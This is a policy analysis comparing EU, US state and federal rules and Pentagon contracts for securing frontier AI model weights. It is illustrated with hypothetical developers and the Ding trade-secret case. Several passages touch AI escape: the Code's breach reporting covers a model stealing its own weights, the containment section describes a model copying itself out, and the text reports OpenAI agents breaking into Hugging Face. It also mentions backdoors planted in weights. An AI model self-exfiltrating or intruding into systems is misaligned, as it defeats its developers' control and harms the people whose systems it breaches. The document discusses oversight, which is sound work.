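Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It has no revenue test, so the well-funded start-up that is exempt from most of SB 53 would have full duties under the European law. The provider must notify the European Commission when a model meets the threshold or when it can reasonably expect the model to do so, according to a compliance guide from SAIG. The provider can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite the computing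 used, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument (EY, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

The duty depends on whether a model is offered in the EU, not on where its developer is located. Harrow would have to comply if it offered its chatbot's model in Europe, even from servers in Texas. It could avoid Article 55 by staying out of Europe, much as it could avoid a defense clause by turning down the contract, but a developer that left Europe would normally lose far more revenue than Harrow's small Pentagon contract brings in.

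The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models placed on the market before then have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

### The security goal in the Code of Practice

Until the EU adopts a harmonized technical standard, a provider can rely on a code of practice to show that it complies with Article 55. The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter gives "adequate" a more specific meaning.

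A signatory first defines a security goal, which names the kinds of attackers its defenses should withstand. The goal must include non-state outside attackers, malicious insiders and any other attackers the developer expects, and must take account of what the model can do. The Code does not expressly require every signatory to withstand a foreign intelligence service, but a developer would have difficulty leaving one out if its model were so valuable that it should expect such an attack.

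The signatory then adopts measures that meet the goal. Those in the Code include:

- keeping a register of every device and location that holds the weights, and encrypting them;
- limiting the people and software that can reach the weights, and reviewing that access regularly;
- running background checks on staff who can read or change the weights;
- checking training data for signs of tampering.

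A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This makes the Code more flexible than a checklist such as NIST SP 800-171, but stricter than a duty to describe and follow one's own practices. For example, a developer cannot comply by announcing that any researcher may copy the weights. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if someone has already published the weights of a more capable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing the less capable model.

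Under the Code, signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt. Such breaches include the theft of weights by a person or by the model itself. Of the rules already in force or enacted in these four places, this is the closest to the reporting clause that S. 4656 would put in Pentagon contracts.

By early August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the relevant one here, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the duty in Article 55 is mandatory. A provider that neither follows the Code nor complies with a harmonized standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. For example, it could present its own security plan with test results and explain how the plan meets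 the law's requirements. A signatory can instead point to specific measures that the Commission has already accepted.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

For the first year, developers had duties under Article 55 but the Commission could not fine them. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. It can require a provider to hand over documents and information, and could use this power to ask who has access to the weights, how the company monitors large transfers, or for the results of its last penetration test. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also order a provider to fix a problem, and in serious cases restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

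These powers let the Commission examine a developer's security before anything goes wrong. Illinois leaves that to a private auditor, and California's attorney general would normally need to suspect a violation first. The Pentagon can ask a supplier similar questions only if their agreement or the procurement rules allow it.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Harrow, 3 percent would be $27 million, or 27 times California's limit for one violation. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving false or incomplete answers. The maximum is unlikely, since the Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted.

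| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Computing threshold | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25, as a presumption |
| Revenue test | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | None |
| Security duty | Publish and follow a plan for unreleased weights | The same, "in detail" | The same as California | Adequate protection of the model and its infrastructure |
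| Report of a weight theft that injures nobody | Normally none | Normally none | Normally none | Within 5 days for Code signatories |
| Required yearly audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Models used only inside the company

The state laws cover models that a large developer keeps for itself, because a model counts as a frontier model if it was trained with enough computing, whether or not outsiders can use it. In California, the developer's framework must address the risks of internal use and the security of unreleased weights. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. New York requires similar summaries, due quarterly under current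 state guidance, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These summaries deal with catastrophic risk, so they need not describe the developer's defenses against theft.

The incident definitions do not exclude internal models either, so they can cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face in July, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model. California would require a report only if the breach caused one of the listed harms or involved the listed kind of deception.

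The RAISE Act covers only models that a developer develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no similar limit in its text. If Harrow trained a model in Texas and only its California staff used it, the RAISE Act would not apply, but it probably would if a research team in Manhattan also ran the model.

The EU act is much less clear about internal models. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market", as quoted in SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. On a literal reading, Harrow could leave its next model poorly guarded until its European launch. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and the Code commits signatories to protect a model throughout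 its life. A developer that plans to sell a model in Europe therefore has good reason to secure it during training.

Article 55 is harder to apply to a model that Harrow never intends to sell. Under Recital 97, the duties should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. But the recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. If Harrow used a private model to write the training data for its public chatbot, the Commission could argue that the private model was essential to the product. Harrow could reply that it had never placed the private model on the market. The private model's weights might be more valuable to a thief than the chatbot's, and SB 53 would require a plan for protecting them, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for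 violating the plan.

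## Federal bills that would bind every frontier developer

A federal statute could put the same security duty on every large developer in the country, including those that sell nothing to the Pentagon. A House discussion draft from June 2026 would require large developers to write and follow a plan for protecting model weights but, like California's SB 53, would let them decide how strict the plan is. A Senate bill from Mark Warner would require developers to give new models to the National Security Agency (NSA) for testing, but would not require any security measures.

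### The Great American AI Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a 269-page discussion draft by Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.). They released it on June 4 to collect comments before introducing a bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

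The draft uses SB 53's computing threshold of 10^26 operations and its $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. It also exempts any developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of $50 million or less in the previous year. A start-up with billions from investors and no sales would therefore have no duties under the draft's frontier rules, though it has light duties in California.

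A large developer would have a year from enactment to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and would then have to follow it. One of the ten required subjects is "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". "Nonpublic" is clearer than SB 53's term, "unreleased". Harrow, the hypothetical developer with $900 million in revenue, has never published the weights behind its public chatbot, so its framework would have to cover those weights as well as the weights of its next model. Like SB 53, the clause does not cover training methods, code or data.

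The draft sets no minimum level of protection, so Harrow could announce that any researcher may copy the weights. But twice a year, Harrow would have to hire an auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The auditor would judge whether the framework was adequate as well as whether Harrow had followed it, which would put some pressure on Harrow to do better. This audit goes further than the Illinois one.

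However, "adequate" here refers to catastrophic risk. An auditor could object to lax security if a thief might use the model to build a biological weapon, but probably not if the thief was a rival that wanted a better chatbot. Harrow could also decline to make the auditor's recommended changes. Under the draft, Harrow would describe the corrective actions it has taken, "if any", and leaving a problem unfixed is not among the audit violations that carry a fine.

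The secretary of commerce could add rules on the "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" for managing catastrophic risk, but this power would expire after three years. The secretary might use it to set a minimum standard for protecting model weights, though developers would probably object that Congress had asked them only to describe their own practices.

The draft differs most from the state laws in how it treats stolen weights. It counts any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. Every developer above the $50 million line would have to report such an incident to CAISI within 15 days of discovering it. If an engineer copied the weights of Harrow's next model without permission, Harrow would have to report it under the draft, while the three state laws normally wouldn't require a report.

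The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. Harrow could owe up to $30 million for publishing its framework 30 days late. The US attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who opted to receive the incident reports. But the federal government could pause a state's case by filing its own, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* points out. The state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits.

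Another section would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report within a year on whether developers adequately protect the weights of highly capable models. Congress could use the findings to decide whether to set a minimum standard.

### The FRONTIER Act and model containment

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft, as a single bill, could have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its sponsors therefore split it up. The rules for frontier developers went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 with four other members from both parties. The bill's stated purpose is federal oversight of frontier AI development and deployment (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

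The lawmakers' summary lists model cards (public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Requirements would vary with the developer's size. None of the listed items is a security standard, although the June draft put its clause on weights in a risk-management framework.

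LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By the start of December, the bill was back with Trahan for reworking.

Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, wants to add language on model containment. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he proposed this in August, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and sought a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it.

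Containment means keeping an AI system inside the computers and networks that its developer has authorized. A containment rule would be meant to prevent a model's escape, whereas most security duties are meant to prevent theft. The two overlap on the server that holds the model's weights. If Harrow limits how much data can leave that server, copying the weights becomes harder for both a dishonest engineer and a model that tries to copy itself. But the limit would not stop a thief from taking a training method, which can fit in a short document.

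The June draft lists "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident, even if no one is hurt, and covers models that a developer uses only internally. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 15 days. A containment rule could also require developers to prevent such breaches, a much heavier duty than reporting them.

### Warner's bill requires testing, not security

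The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), from Senator Warner, a Virginia Democrat, defines a frontier model by what it can do, with no computing or revenue threshold. It covers a model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could modify to do so. A new board at NIST would develop the tests.

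This definition would not go out of date as training becomes cheaper, and it would cover the well-funded start-up that the House draft exempts. However, it is less predictable, because a developer can count its computing operations in advance but might not know how the board would classify its model. The bill also sets no deadline for the board's tests.

At least 21 days before offering a covered model, the developer would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to it, including its weights and the software needed to run it. The developer would also have to register the model with NIST. After testing the model, the NSA would share nonbinding guidance on security threats to it and on how foreign governments might misuse it.

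Harrow could comply with all of this while letting every employee copy its weights. It would not have to tell the NSA about a model it kept for internal use. The board would publish best practices for cybersecurity and for assessing employees who have access to AI systems, but no developer would have to adopt them. Reporting to the bill's incident database would also be voluntary.

The testing could even add a small risk, because if the NSA received a full copy of the weights, thieves would have another target. The bill calls for a secure environment but also opens the test-bed to operators of critical infrastructure and qualified outside researchers. The word "access" might allow the NSA to test the model on Harrow's own servers, which would avoid a second copy.

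A developer would owe at least $100,000 for each day it kept a model on the market without the NSA's guidance. The bill states no maximum. The attorney general would first have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and grant access.

The bill contains one program aimed at foreign espionage. For at least three years, the NSA would share intelligence about threats to AI supply chains with companies that provide AI to federal agencies. The program could not set security standards for participants, and developers with no federal customers could not take part.

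| | House discussion draft | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers above 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue; framework and audits only above $500 million | Any provider of a model with dangerous capabilities |
| Assets a developer must protect | Nonpublic weights | None |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a framework; undergo audits | Give the NSA access; register the model |
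| Report of a weight theft that injures nobody | Within 15 days | Voluntary |
| Models used only internally | Covered | Not covered |
| Agencies | CAISI and the attorney general | NSA, NIST and the attorney general |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation per day | At least $100,000 per day |
| Latest status | Split into separate bills | Published text without a bill number |

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, also wants to make government reviews of AI models mandatory. He and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed the American AI Security Act in November 2026. A mandatory review would protect weights only if the reviewers examined the developer's own security and could order changes.

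### Three years without state laws

The June draft would also pre-empt some state laws. For three years, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically regulating the development of an AI model. States could keep laws of general application, such as those on privacy, and rules about what happens after a developer deploys a model.

Trahan's office named two California laws that the draft would affect, one requiring summaries of training data and one on watermarking AI content. The office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", Saxena reports. Critics see little difference between federalizing these laws and abolishing them, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

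Part of SB 53's security clause might survive. If "unreleased" weights include those behind Harrow's public chatbot, California could argue that guarding them takes place after deployment. It could not make that argument about the weights of Harrow's next model, which Harrow has not deployed.

The ban on state laws has no delayed start, but the main federal duties do. Suppose the president signed the draft on March 1, 2027:

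| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | States can no longer enforce their laws on AI development |
| August 28, 2027 | Deadline for CAISI to set up its system for incident reports |
| March 1, 2028 | Deadline for federal frameworks and for hiring the first auditors |
| March 1, 2030 | Federal framework, reporting and audit duties expire, and so does the ban on state laws |

For up to a year, no state or federal frontier law would require Harrow to have a plan to protect the weights of its next model. In April 2027, it could stop requiring two people to approve every copy, and would not have to publish a justification. In May, an engineer could copy the weights without anyone else's approval, and California could not sue over either event. The draft's whistleblower protections would already apply, but they cover reports about violations of federal AI law, and Harrow might not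 yet have violated any.

The practical loss would be smaller than it appears in the table because the state laws require so little. Many large developers would probably keep their published frameworks in place while preparing the federal version. The EU's Article 55 would still bind those that offer models in Europe. Congress could still close the gap by starting pre-emption on the day the federal duties begin.

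The end of the period could be worse than the start, because the federal duties would expire if Congress did not renew the law by March 2030, after large developers had owed about two years of compliance. States could then enforce their own laws again, although a developer might argue that a state would first have to pass again any law that Congress had forbidden it to "continue in effect".

The June draft was at least the third recent attempt in Congress to pre-empt state AI laws. Tech Times reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, and that an attempt to put pre-emption in the fiscal 2026 defense act also failed. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

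### The case against a general mandate

A developer can turn down a contract but not a statute, so the cost of a badly designed duty matters more in legislation. The June draft would require audits every six months and let CAISI charge large developers fees to recover its expenses. Those fees would burden the smallest of the large developers most. The draft authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI. If ten developers split that sum equally, each would pay $10 million, about 1.1 percent of Harrow's revenue but only about 0.02 percent of Anthropic's $47 billion run rate.

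The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that they have limited its reach. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said it focuses "only on the handful of companies" with the most advanced models, Ripon Advance reports, and Obernolte said it would give developers "clear rules of the road". A single national framework could also cost a developer less than following three state laws, though the saving is modest while those laws are so similar.

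Detailed security rules can quickly become outdated and might then prevent developers from adopting safer ways to store weights. The House draft avoids this problem by letting each developer choose its controls, and Warner's bill by requiring none. A more serious objection to both proposals is that developers would pay for audits or testing without any guarantee that their weights became safer. Congress could instead specify which attackers developers must be able to withstand and let them choose the methods, much as the EU's Code of Practice does.

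Government agencies may also struggle to carry out the bills. Under the House draft, the Commerce Department would have 60 days to establish CAISI on its new legal footing and three more months to appoint a director. That would leave about seven months before the first deadline to write rules on auditors' independence and license enough auditors. If too few were licensed, Harrow could be unable to comply even if it wanted to. The $100 million a year is only an authorization, and Congress would have to provide the money separately.

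The House draft would burden smaller developers less than Warner's bill, which could require a company with ten employees to register its model and wait 21 days. Warner's supporters could answer that a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. A revenue test also exempts a start-up when it may have the least money for security.

Under Warner's bill, a company that forgot to notify the NSA could normally avoid a penalty by withdrawing its model, but a developer that publishes its weights can't recall copies people have already downloaded. The House draft fits open models better because its security clause covers only nonpublic weights.

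The main argument for a mandate is that developers may spend too little on security, since part of the harm from a theft of model weights falls on others. A mandate would correct this only if it changed how developers protect those weights. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already have support from both large developers and safety advocates. These measures also interfere least with a developer's research, which may help explain why they are easier to agree on than a minimum security standard.

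### The voluntary alternatives

President Trump's June 2 order, Executive Order 14409, provides for voluntary reviews of new models and disclaims mandatory licensing. A developer that releases a model without a review breaks no rule. The rulings on the vaccine mandate suggest that a future president would probably need a new law to make the reviews compulsory for every developer.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so a developer that neglected its security would face no fine under it, though breaking a public commitment might embarrass the developer.

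Section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 defense act requires the NSA to produce voluntary security guidance for developers. The guidance could gain some force if Congress passed the House draft, which would require each developer to explain in its framework how it incorporates national standards and recognized best practices. An auditor could then ask Harrow why it had not followed the NSA's guidance.

Voluntary measures can start sooner than a law and are easier to revise, and developers may speak more openly to an agency that cannot fine them. But developers can decline to take part, and those with the weakest security may be the least willing to let the government inspect it.

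### What the November elections change

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll, a majority of voters called AI and data centers a major factor in how they voted. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by January 2027.

A Democratic majority will not be enough to pass a law. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed a bill, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans even if every Democrat voted in favor.

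Democrats also have not settled who will write the legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI as of October, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one. Lau and colleagues think the shape of any AI legislation is unclear and that states may move faster than Congress. Crowell & Moring is also unsure of the scope and timing of any law.

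Pre-emption will probably be harder to pass than it was before the election. House Democrats, whose commission opposed the June draft, will be in the majority. Democrats also took full control of six more states, whose leaders may want to pass their own AI laws. Dropping pre-emption could win Democratic votes, but the bill might then lose the support of Republicans and developers who want one national standard.

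## Which developers and systems each route reaches

The table below applies the main instruments to ten real companies and to Larch, a hypothetical start-up that has raised $3 billion from investors, trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and made no sales. A company counts as bound if the instrument requires it, or would require it, to protect its models or report on how it protects them. In the column for other-transaction agreements (OTs), a company counts as bound if it holds a known prototype agreement, although outsiders cannot see whether the agreement contains security terms.

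Developers seldom publish how much computing they use, so some entries are based on assumptions. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, SpaceX and Meta have very probably all passed 10^26 operations, and each is assumed to offer a model above 10^25 operations in Europe. The Pentagon columns include only publicly known agreements for AI. The last column is based on the House discussion draft of June 2026 because Senator Warner's bill includes no security duties.

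| Company | Standard DFARS clauses | OT terms | Section 1513, once implemented | S. 5601, if passed | State laws | EU Article 55 | House draft, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unclear: form of 2026 deals | Bound: 2025 OT | Bound: Pentagon deals | Unclear: value of deals | Bound: revenue and computing | Bound: offers models in EU | Bound: revenue and computing |
| Google | Unclear: form of 2026 deals | Bound: 2025 OT | Bound: Pentagon deals | Unclear: value of deals | Bound: revenue and computing | Bound: offers models in EU | Bound: revenue and computing |
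| SpaceX (xAI) | Unclear: form of 2026 deals | Bound: 2025 OT, very likely | Bound: Pentagon deals | Unclear: value of deals | Bound: affiliates' revenue counts | Bound: offers models in EU | Bound: affiliates' revenue counts |
| Anthropic | Not bound: contracts canceled | Not bound: contracts canceled | Not bound: no known current deal | Not bound: no known current deal | Bound: revenue and computing | Bound: offers models in EU | Bound: revenue and computing |
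| Meta | Not bound: no known deal | Not bound: no known deal | Not bound: no known deal | Not bound: no known deal | Bound: revenue and computing | Bound: signing the Code is optional | Bound: revenue and computing |
| Microsoft | Unclear: form of May deal | Unclear: form of May deal | Bound: May deal | Unclear: value of deals | Unclear: computing for its own models | Unclear: computing for its own models | Unclear: computing for its own models |
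| Amazon | Unclear: form of May deal | Unclear: form of May deal | Bound: May deal | Unclear: value of deals | Unclear: computing for its own models | Unclear: computing for its own models | Unclear: computing for its own models |
| Reflection | Unclear: form of May deal | Unclear: form of May deal | Bound: May deal | Unclear: value of deal, research spending | Unclear: revenue and computing | Unclear: computing, EU sales | Unclear: revenue and computing |
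| Larch (hypothetical) | Not bound: no deal | Not bound: no deal | Not bound: no deal | Not bound: no deal | Not bound to protect weights: no revenue | Not bound: offers nothing in EU | Not bound: no revenue |
| Mistral | Not bound: no known deal | Not bound: no known deal | Not bound: no known deal | Not bound: no known deal | Unclear: revenue and computing | Unclear: computing | Unclear: revenue and computing |
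| DeepSeek | Not bound: Pentagon may not buy from it | Not bound: same ban | Not bound: same ban | Not bound: same ban | Unclear: revenue and computing | Unclear: computing, EU offering | Unclear: revenue and computing |

Section 1513 would bind six of these companies, and the state laws clearly bind five. Only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX are clearly in both groups.

Some entries in the Pentagon columns are unclear because the government, which knows the answers, has not published the agreements. The unclear entries in the other columns depend on a company's revenue and computing, which a regulator could ask for.

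### Companies that only one route reaches

Anthropic has duties under state law but is not part of the May 2026 defense agreements. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company after their dispute over military use, and Hegseth later denied a request to reconsider Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. California law still requires Anthropic to publish and follow a plan for protecting its unreleased weights.

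Section 1513 might still apply to Anthropic. In the text that AGORA reproduces, covered AI includes systems acquired by the Defense Department or "an element of the Department." The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Department and reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April. It is unclear whether the NSA has an agreement with Anthropic to deploy Mythos, but if it does, Anthropic could be a covered entity despite its exclusion from other defense work.

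Defense contracts may cover the start-up Reflection even if legislation does not. Reflection joined the May agreements, so section 1513 should apply to it once the Pentagon writes the requirements. But if its revenue and that of its affiliates is $500 million or less, California does not require it to have a plan for protecting its weights. At $50 million or less, the House draft would exempt it entirely. S. 5601 might not cover it either if its Pentagon deals or research spending are too small.

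The contract route could be more effective for a company like this than it was for Anthropic. If a start-up earned $100 million a year, a $20 million Pentagon order would be a fifth of its revenue. Its managers would think harder about refusing a security clause than Anthropic's managers would over an award worth 0.2 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

Neither route reaches Larch, because it has no Pentagon agreement and its revenue is too low for the main security duty in the state laws to apply. Article 55 would matter only if Larch planned to offer its model in Europe.

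Larch could also remain exempt after it started selling products. California's threshold is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, so if Larch launched a product in January 2027 and earned $2 billion that year, it would not need a plan for securing its weights until 2028.

The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of part of the House draft, might treat Larch differently. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that audits and assessments would depend on a company's revenue and resources. If "resources" includes money from investors, Larch might have duties before its first sale. Saxena instead reports that the bill's obligations would depend on what a system can do, which could also cover Larch. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and Larch's position would depend on the bill's exact wording.

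S. 5601 already contains a test that would solve the problem. The test is based on a company's research spending, which a well-funded start-up cannot avoid if it wants to train a frontier model. The bill applies the test only to companies that sell, or want to sell, AI to the Pentagon, but a general statute could apply it to all companies.

The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler, would apply to covered models whether or not their developers sell to the Pentagon. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, along with information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model and could extend that by another 30. The developer would generally have to adopt the NSA's recommendations before deployment, so the agency could perhaps insist on better protection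 for the weights. However, the NSA would review models for capabilities that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Larch could also avoid a review for as long as it didn't release its model.

Voluntary programs are open to Larch as well. The June executive order invites developers to submit models that meet a classified threshold of cyber capability, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The NSA must also share its security guidance under section 6601 with private companies and researchers, in classified and unclassified versions, according to *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* by the law firm WilmerHale.

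### Mistral and DeepSeek

The EU's lower computing threshold makes a large difference for Mistral, a French developer. If Mistral offered a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, Article 55 would presumptively require adequate security for that model, regardless of Mistral's revenue. The three state laws would not apply because the model's training would reach only half their computing threshold.

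Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 defense act prohibits the Pentagon and its contractors from using systems made by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, though according to WilmerHale the secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research and evaluation. A House bill introduced in October, H.R. 10670, would keep Chinese models with published weights off government devices generally and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. These measures protect the government from DeepSeek's models without imposing any security duties on DeepSeek.

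California's SB 53 could apply to DeepSeek, because its text is not limited to American companies. DeepSeek would need a plan for securing its weights only if it exceeded both the computing and revenue thresholds. Even then, the state would probably struggle to collect a fine from a company with its staff and assets in China.

### Developers that publish their weights

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, and Meta and Mistral have done the same with some of theirs. SB 53 and the House draft exclude these weights from their security duties because there is no need to steal weights that anyone can download.

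The contract route also loses much of its reach when a developer publishes its model, because the Pentagon can download the model and run it on its own machines without signing anything with the developer. The Pentagon may then have "acquired" the model under section 1513, but the developer would not be a covered entity because it would have no agreement with the Pentagon.

Developers that publish their model weights still have secrets. Before publication, their weights are as secret as any other developer's, though a thief who copied them a month early would have them only a month before everyone else. A thief might get more lasting value from the training methods, or from an early version without safety training, which the developer may never publish. The developer may also decide to keep its next model private.

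Sabotage is a bigger problem for published weights than for private ones. If an intruder planted a backdoor before publication, every downloaded copy would contain it, and the developer could not recall those copies. SB 53 addresses part of this risk by requiring a large developer's plan to cover unauthorized modification of the weights before release.

### The four layers

The next table shows how much of a developer's operation each instrument covers, assuming that the instrument binds the developer in the first place.

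| Instrument | Government deployment | Commercial service | Unreleased weights | Rest of the development environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DFARS clauses | Covered: holds government information | Not covered, unless government information enters | Not covered, unless government information enters | Not covered, unless government information enters |
| OT terms | Unclear: terms unpublished | Unclear: terms unpublished | Unclear: terms unpublished | Unclear: terms unpublished |
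| Section 1513, once implemented | Covered | Unclear: depends on "acquired" | Not covered until the Pentagon acquires the model | Unclear: at most, what went into an acquired model |
| S. 5601, if passed | Reports only | Reports only | Reports only | Reports only, mainly on staff and access |
| State laws | Unclear: are these weights "unreleased"? | Unclear: are these weights "unreleased"? | Covered | Not covered |
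| EU Article 55 | Unclear: only if the EU gets the same model | Covered | Covered if the developer plans an EU release | Partly covered: infrastructure, and perhaps methods and data |
| House draft, if passed | Covered: weights only | Covered: weights only | Covered | Not covered |

The state laws and the House draft protect weights, while the standard DFARS clauses protect the government's information. A developer with both duties could therefore have rules for its next model's weights and the Pentagon's conversations, but none for the research documents that explain how that model was trained.

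An OT could require protection for those documents, but the terms of the known agreements are unpublished. Of the other instruments in the table, only section 1513 and Article 55 might require it, and both arguments are open to challenge. Section 1513 lists training methods only for AI that the Pentagon has acquired, and the EU act mentions algorithms only in a recital.

### An insider copies an unreleased model

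Harrow, the hypothetical developer with $900 million in revenue, has a $15 million Pentagon contract. A second hypothetical developer is identical except that it sells nothing to the government. In March 2027, an engineer at each company copies the weights of its next model and leaves. Both companies had promised in their published frameworks that two people would approve every copy, but neither enforced the rule. Both plan to sell the new model in Europe.

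Under the rules in force at that point, Harrow's Pentagon contract would normally make no difference. The standard DFARS clauses do not cover the stolen weights, because the training cluster holds no government information. California could sue both companies for breaking their own rule and seek up to $1 million per violation. New York could do the same if the companies develop, deploy or operate the model there. Neither state would normally require a report of the theft. Illinois's framework and audit duties would not begin until January 2028.

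The European Commission could ask both companies whether their defenses against malicious insiders were adequate. A company that had signed the EU's Code of Practice would also have committed to reporting the theft within five days.

If Harrow's contract had a specially negotiated clause covering unreleased weights, the Pentagon could use whatever remedies the contract provided. Section 1513 would not cover the new model, even once implemented, because the Pentagon had not yet acquired it.

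The pending bills would treat the theft in different ways:

- Under S. 4656, Harrow would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon, provided that the secretary had designated its model as a frontier model. The twin would have no such duty.
- S. 5601 would not apply to either company, because Harrow's contract is far below $100 million.
- Under the House draft, both companies would have 15 days to tell the Commerce Department, and both could face fines for failing to follow their frameworks.
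- Warner's bill and the American AI Security Act would require nothing yet, because neither company had offered or released the model.

The FRONTIER Act would also give the commerce secretary a stronger power than a fine. WLRN reports that the secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A developer that left a dangerous model almost unguarded might meet that test. But suspending Harrow's training after the theft would not affect the copy the engineer had taken.

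### The former Google engineer

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding on the espionage counts and upheld the others, as reported in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Senator Banks still cited the espionage conviction in his October letter to the Pentagon, according to IANS.

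Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. Chhabria found too little evidence of this. In his view, the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). On September 1 he sentenced Ding to a year in prison, minus one day, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too low for the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

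Ding took more than 2,000 pages about the supercomputing centers where Google trains and runs large models, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a specialized network card. Ding did not take model weights. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

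According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding's job authorized him to see this kind of material. Starting in May 2022, he copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He uploaded more than 1,000 files over about a year.

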